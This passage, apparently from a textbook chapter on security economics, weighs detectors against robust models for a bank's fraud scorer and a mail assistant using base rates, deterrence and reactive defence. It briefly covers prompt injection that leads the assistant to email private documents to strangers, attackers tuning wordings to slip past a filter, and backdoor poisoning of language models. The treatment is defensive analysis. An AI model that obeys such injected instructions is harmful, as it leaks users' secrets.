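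Axelsson's example is a small computer network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins. A detector that catches both and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000 gives about one false alarm a day, so two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent are real. Axelsson compared these requirements with published tests and found several detectors whose false alarm rates were 10 to 1,000 times too high. The best detectors that looked for known attacks came close to meeting the requirements, but in one large test detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new.

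Those test results are more than 25 years old and are weak evidence of how today's products perform. Axelsson also calls the assumed number of break-ins subjective. But the formula holds for any detector, and a better algorithm helps only as far as it improves D or F.

### What a detector is worth

A low share of real alarms can still be good enough if alarms are cheap to answer. Let a be the number of attacks a day and h the number of harmless payments. Let R be the loss that the bank avoids by catching one attack, and k the cost of handling one alarm. Then

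daily value = a·D·R − k·(a·D + h·F)

Suppose each successful attack costs the bank $500 and each alarm costs $5. The noisy detector, with its 1 per cent false alarm rate, saves the bank $45,000 a day, but its 10,089 alarms cost $50,445, so the bank would lose $5,445 a day by using it. The quiet detector, at 0.01 per cent, catches the same attacks with about 190 alarms and saves the bank about $44,050 a day after the cost of alarms.

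Setting the value to zero gives the highest false alarm rate the bank can afford:

F = a·D·(R − k) / (h·k) = 0.89 per cent

If the bank acts so late that it recovers only a tenth of each loss, R is $50 and the limit falls to 0.08 per cent.

For a single alarm, the same condition means that answering it pays if the chance that it is real exceeds k/R, which is $5/$500, or 1 per cent. Only 0.89 per cent of the noisy detector's alarms are real, just below this threshold. Axelsson wanted a much higher share of alarms to be real because the alarms in that example go to one security officer with other duties. If each of the bank's alarms took an analyst five minutes, the noisy detector would need about 105 analysts working eight-hour days, and the quiet one would need two.

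### The same calculation for a robust model

Preventive defences also make mistakes with honest customers. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model with one trained to resist evasion. In their notation A is the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. The two models cost the same when

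cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐ·p = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐ·p·(1 − A + z)

On the left, every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. On the right, attacks on the robust model succeed only as often as it makes ordinary errors. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy that is worth accepting:

z = cₐ·p·A / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐ·p)

The paper's simplified equation leaves out a factor of z in one term, so anyone applying the model should start from the full version above.

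If a model is 95 per cent accurate, each ordinary error costs $5 and the same 100 attacks cost $500 each, a robust replacement breaks even when it lowers accuracy by 0.94 percentage points. With a drop of 2 points, it prevents $46,500 a day in attack losses but makes about 20,000 more ordinary errors, for a net loss of $53,490 a day. With a drop of 0.1 point, the net gain is about $42,450 a day.

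| Defence | Extra mistakes on harmless payments | Daily result |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet detector | 0.01 per cent | gain of $44,050 |
| Robust model, small accuracy loss | 0.1 per cent | gain of $42,450 |
| Noisy detector | 1 per cent | loss of $5,445 |
| Robust model, large accuracy loss | 2 per cent | loss of $53,490 |

The ranking depends on how often each defence gets honest payments wrong. The two break-even points, 0.89 and 0.94 per cent, are close together because an extra mistake costs $5 in both calculations and both defences stop most attacks. A bank should prefer prevention if its detector is noisy and its robust model is good, and detection if the reverse is true.

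The equation favors the robust model by assuming that attacks on it succeed no more often than chance errors occur. Robust image classifiers still fail on many deliberately altered inputs. If the model with the small accuracy loss stopped only half the attacks, its gain would fall to about $20,000.

The table also leaves out the cost of training. Raff and colleagues write that a robust model can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation to train. If the bank's nightly run costs $40, a thousandfold increase would bring it to $40,000, almost the whole gain of $42,450. Adversarial training with the eleven gradients per example calculated earlier would bring it to $440.

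Using both defences gains less than the sum of their separate gains. If the robust model with the small accuracy loss is in place, only about five attacks a day get through. The quiet detector would catch four or five of them but still raise 100 false alarms, so its value would drop from $44,050 to about $1,770 a day. Fewer than 5 per cent of its alarms would be real. Good prevention makes detection less useful because it lowers the base rate of attacks. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, who study how a firewall and an intrusion detector affect each other's value, similarly argue that the settings of one affect the settings of the other.

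### Who needs a robust model?

Raff and colleagues use their equation to argue that most companies don't need robust models. They rate nine combinations of attack and attacker's knowledge for an average company:

| Attack | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Copying the model or extracting its training data | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
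| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

"Solvable" means that other tools, such as differential privacy, deal with the attack well enough. White-box attacks are called impractical because someone who knows everything about a company's systems usually has an easier way to do harm. For instance, a person with secret access to a hospital's computers could change the diagnosis in a patient's record instead of altering a scan to fool a model. That leaves evasion by attackers with limited knowledge as the only threat against which a robust model would be an important defence.

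Raff and colleagues then look at eight published cases. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and faked video to pass a face recognition check at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million. The researchers would have replaced or supplemented the face check, for example by registering people in person and giving them a key for signing invoices. In another, someone extracted a list of trusted text strings from the antivirus product Cylance and added those strings to malware, which the product classified as harmless. In this case, the researchers consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies, because anybody can buy the product and take it apart.

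These cases support a narrower conclusion than the title *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* might suggest to the bank. Raff and colleagues make exceptions for banks, governments and companies that supply models to others, because the rewards for attacking them are so high. Many of the alternatives they recommend are also preventive, such as signing keys and requiring a credit card to open an account. The paper therefore argues more against robust machine learning, an expensive kind of prevention, than for detectors.

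The rating for poisoning looks doubtful now that 250 documents have been enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. Raff and colleagues also multiply a probability "near zero" by a cost they call large and conclude that the result is near zero, which does not follow. If the fraud ring's $560,000 theft had a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given year, the expected loss would be $5,600, which is more than some of the cheaper checks would cost. Their probability, p, is also the share of predictions that are attacks, which suits evasion but not poisoning, because one successful poisoning attack can spoil the scores of thousands of later payments.

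### Deterrence

So far this section has treated the number of attacks as fixed. Detection may also reduce it, because people who expect to get caught may not try. Lampson (2009), a computer scientist at Microsoft, argues that security outside computing depends mainly on this deterrent. A burglar can get past most front doors, but the small chance of going to prison makes burglary a poor way to earn a living. He concludes in *Computer Security in the Real World* that detecting attacks, recovering from them and punishing the attackers matter more than prevention.

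For example, suppose a thief earns $400 from each fraudulent payment, the bank detects one in ten of these payments, and the police convict the thief in one of every hundred detected cases. The chance of punishment is then 1 in 1,000 per payment, so a rational thief would carry on unless the punishment were as bad as losing $400,000.

Lampson accepts that deterrence works badly on the internet because attackers are hard to find. He proposes accepting risky inputs only from people who are accountable, meaning that somebody can punish them if they misbehave. Punishment doesn't always require a name and address. For example, the sender of an unsolicited email could attach a link that makes the sender give a dollar to charity if the recipient clicks it. Banks can also cancel transactions, and Lampson calls undoing transactions in this way the financial system's main security tool.

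Blocking cards can deter thieves in the same way. If a thief pays $20 for each stolen card and tries one $400 payment with it, the thief loses money on average once the bank blocks more than 95 per cent of such payments. At 90 per cent, the thief still makes an average of $20 a card.

A detector can also weaken deterrence. *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2002) treats detection as a game between a company and its dishonest users. The company can investigate any user, at a cost, and a detector helps it choose whom to investigate. The company then concentrates on the users the detector flags and investigates the others less, so an attacker whom the detector misses is safer than before. If the detector misses too many attackers, attacks become more frequent than they would be without it.

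When the company investigates some users but not all, the detection rate has to exceed

attacker's gain / (chance that an investigation finds the attack × penalty)

for the detector to deter anyone. Suppose an attack is worth $400, investigations find 80 per cent of the attacks they look into, and the penalty is as bad as losing $625. The critical rate is then 400 / (0.8 × 625) = 80 per cent. A detector that catches 90 per cent of attacks would reduce their number, and one that catches 70 per cent would increase it.

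*The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* (2005), a later analysis, also finds such a critical rate. It attributes a detector's positive value to deterrence rather than to better detection itself, and adds that a company never loses by having a detector if it chooses the best settings for the attackers it faces.

These results assume that attackers know the odds of being caught and fear the penalty. If a card thief risks only a $20 card, the critical rate is 2,500 per cent, which no detector can reach. The thief will attack no matter what detector the bank installs, so the detector is worth its cost only if it recovers more than that in losses.

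### Which attacks suit detection

The most obvious reason to choose detection is that prevention can be too expensive. Lampson gives the example of safe deposit boxes, which protect valuables very well but are so expensive and inconvenient that people use them only for things they seldom need and can't easily replace. By the same reasoning, the bank shouldn't buy a robust model that costs it $53,490 a day. But some prevention is almost free. If the bank deletes the exception for supermarkets from its approve-or-hold rule, attackers can no longer exploit it, and the bank doesn't need a detector for it. The bank also can't assume that it can detect the attacks it can't prevent, because detection and prevention can be equally hard, as Tramèr's theorem shows for small changes to an input.

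It also matters whether the bank can undo the harm. In the formula, R is the part of the loss that detection still saves, and if it falls to $5 the detector is worthless even with no false alarms. The bank can sometimes raise R by changing the process around the model. Suppose new shops had to wait 30 days for each payment. Customers take 14 days on average to report a fraud, so with the exponential curve used earlier, about 88 per cent of victims would complain before the ring's shop received their money. The bank would catch no more frauds, but it could cancel most of them. Honest new shops would also have to wait for their money.

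*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) formalizes the importance of survivable losses. It describes a system as a map of the moves open to an attacker, such as moving from a web server to a database. The defender divides a fixed budget among the moves, and spending more on a move makes it more expensive for the attacker. A reactive defender knows only the moves that past attackers have used, and after each attack shifts some of the budget towards the moves in that attack.

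Suppose each attack doubles the weight of the route it used, and the routes are equally hard to defend. After one attack through the merchant model, the bank spends its whole budget there. If the second attack is by poisoning, the bank splits the budget equally between the two routes, and if the third is also by poisoning, it spends two-thirds on defending against poisoning. Doubling the weights shifts the budget quickly, which keeps the example short, but Barth and colleagues warn against overreacting to the last attack.

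They proved that over enough attacks, the attacker's return (total gains divided by total costs) gets as close as one likes to the return against the best fixed defence. This holds even though the fixed defence's designer knew the whole map in advance, and even if the attacker can see how the reactive defender has divided the budget. The result requires that no single attack be catastrophic and that the defender be able to move the budget without penalty. The defender must also notice the attacks, so the theorem is only useful to a bank that has working detectors.

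In the model, no amount of spending closes a route completely, so it leaves out the best case for prevention. It also compares averages over many attacks, but a bank that suffers one large poisoning attack every ten years would learn very slowly.

Attacks that take many tries are better suited to detection than the single-payment figures suggest. As in the lockout example, catching one try in ten can be enough to stop most thieves before they succeed. The bank could also use repetition to reduce false alarms, by acting only when the noisy detector flags three payments in a row on the same card. It would then act on 73 per cent of thieves who make three payments (0.9³) and, if flags on honest payments were independent, on one honest customer in a million. They aren't independent, since a customer on holiday may look unusual all week, but the rule would still remove many false alarms. It would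 not stop a thief who needs only one payment.

A detector is most valuable if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the model it protects. If the quiet detector catches 90 per cent of ordinary frauds but only 30 per cent of payments designed to fool the scorer, its value falls from $44,050 to $14,350 a day against thieves who use such payments. A detector is more independent of the scorer when it uses information that the thief can't control, such as what the cardholder says on the phone.

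Sethi and colleagues warn that a strict model makes successful attacks harder to detect, and they illustrate this with a system of N yes-or-no features in which honest inputs have "yes" for every one. A strict model accepts only that exact combination, so a random guess has a 1 in 2ᴺ chance of getting past it. A simple model checks one feature, so half of all guesses get past it. With ten features, the strict model is 512 times harder to evade. But an attacker who evades it has matched the exact pattern of honest inputs, and no detector that uses the same ten features can then distinguish the attack from an honest input. An attacker who evades the simple model has only a 1 in 512 chance of having matched that pattern, so the defender can usually find a difference and retrain the model. The example assumes blind guessing, which makes the strict model look harder to evade than it would be for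 a skilled attacker.

Finally, detection helps only if someone responds in time to reduce the loss. If the bank acts on the quiet detector's alarms before the goods leave the shop, it avoids the full $500 loss per attack. If it responds an hour later and recovers only $50 per attack, the detector's daily value falls from $44,050 to $3,550.

### When the secret has already gone

The mail assistant is an example of the opposite case. Lampson lists recovery among the basic strategies of defence but points out that it doesn't help with secrecy. Once a stranger has read a medical report, the user can't make it secret again. Some leaks are partly reversible. For example, the user can change a leaked password, but this only helps if they learn of the leak before the thief logs in.

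Suppose the assistant sends 50,000 emails a day for its 10,000 users. Once a day, an injected instruction makes it send a user's private document to a stranger, costing that user $10,000. A perfect detector that reviews sent mail the next morning would find every leak, but too late to prevent these losses. It could still protect other users if the maker recognises the injected email and blocks further copies.

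A filter that checks each message before it leaves saves about $8,975 a day if it catches 90 per cent of the leaks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of legitimate messages, at 50 cents of the user's time per flag. A fixed rule could instead require the user to approve every message to a new address. If 2 per cent of messages go to new addresses, users get 1,000 approval requests a day, or one each every ten days, at a total cost of $500 a day. If they wrongly approve one leak in ten, the rule saves $8,500 a day.

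The filter is slightly better on these figures. But attackers can test wordings until the filter passes them. If that cut its detection rate to 30 per cent, the filter would save only $2,975 a day. The rule triggers a question to the user whatever the injected email contains. However, an attacker who has taken over the account of one of the user's contacts could avoid triggering it, and users who see too many questions may start approving everything.

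Lampson proposed that people keep two machines, a green one for important data that accepts input only from accountable sources, and a red one for everything else. The mail assistant's maker could similarly run two copies of the assistant. One would have access to private files and payments but read mail only from senders the user can hold to account. The other would read strangers' mail and have no access to secrets. Lampson admitted that nobody knew how to let users move information between the two machines without losing too much security. The assistant would have the same problem whenever a stranger's email contained something the user wanted to act on.

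### Tired staff, new attacks and unknown numbers

People who receive too many false alarms stop taking them seriously. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security and relied on studies of control rooms, such as those in power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most operators lose faith in a device long before half its alarms are false. Axelsson also mentions old security lore that an intruder should try to get round an alarm system during normal working hours, because guards who are used to false alarms are more likely to be lax if it goes off.

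If the bank's analysts wrongly dismissed half the real alarms, the quiet detector would still gain the bank $21,550 a day, while the noisy one would lose it $27,945. The bank can spread the work of checking alarms by texting each cardholder instead of alerting an analyst. A customer who makes 500 payments a year would get five false alarms in that time from the noisy detector, and one every 20 years from the quiet one. But attackers can still cause alarms on purpose, as the extortionist who wants the bank to refuse genuine customers would.

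Attackers also adapt, so a detection rate measured last year may be far higher than today's. The bank's quiet detector would still pay for itself if it caught only two of 100 attacks a day. The greater danger is that the bank goes on believing it catches 90 and cancels other defences. Attackers adapt to robust models too, so adaptation isn't a reason to prefer prevention in general, but it does favour rules that work whatever the attacker writes.

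The number of attacks is the least certain figure in these calculations. The noisy detector loses money at 100 attacks a day and makes money at 113, and no bank knows its attack rate that precisely. Raff and colleagues recommend random audits to put an upper limit on the rate. But to be 95 per cent confident that there are fewer than 100 attacks among a million payments, the bank would have to audit about 30,000 payments and find no attacks. At $5 a call, that would cost $150,000. The quiet detector is worth using if there are at least two attacks a day, so the bank can choose it without knowing the rate precisely.

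For rare attacks, such as a backdoor in the merchant model, audits and past records give no useful rate. The bank can still work out how likely an attack would have to be to justify preventing it. If a backdoor would cost $5,000,000 and training its own merchant model would cost $200,000 a year, replacing the vendor's model pays if the chance of an attack is above 4 per cent a year. Raff and colleagues rate poisoning as close to impossible, which is a reason to keep the vendor's model, but the attack tree gives a reason to replace it, since it put the cost of breaking into the vendor at $3,000 for each of its 50 client banks.
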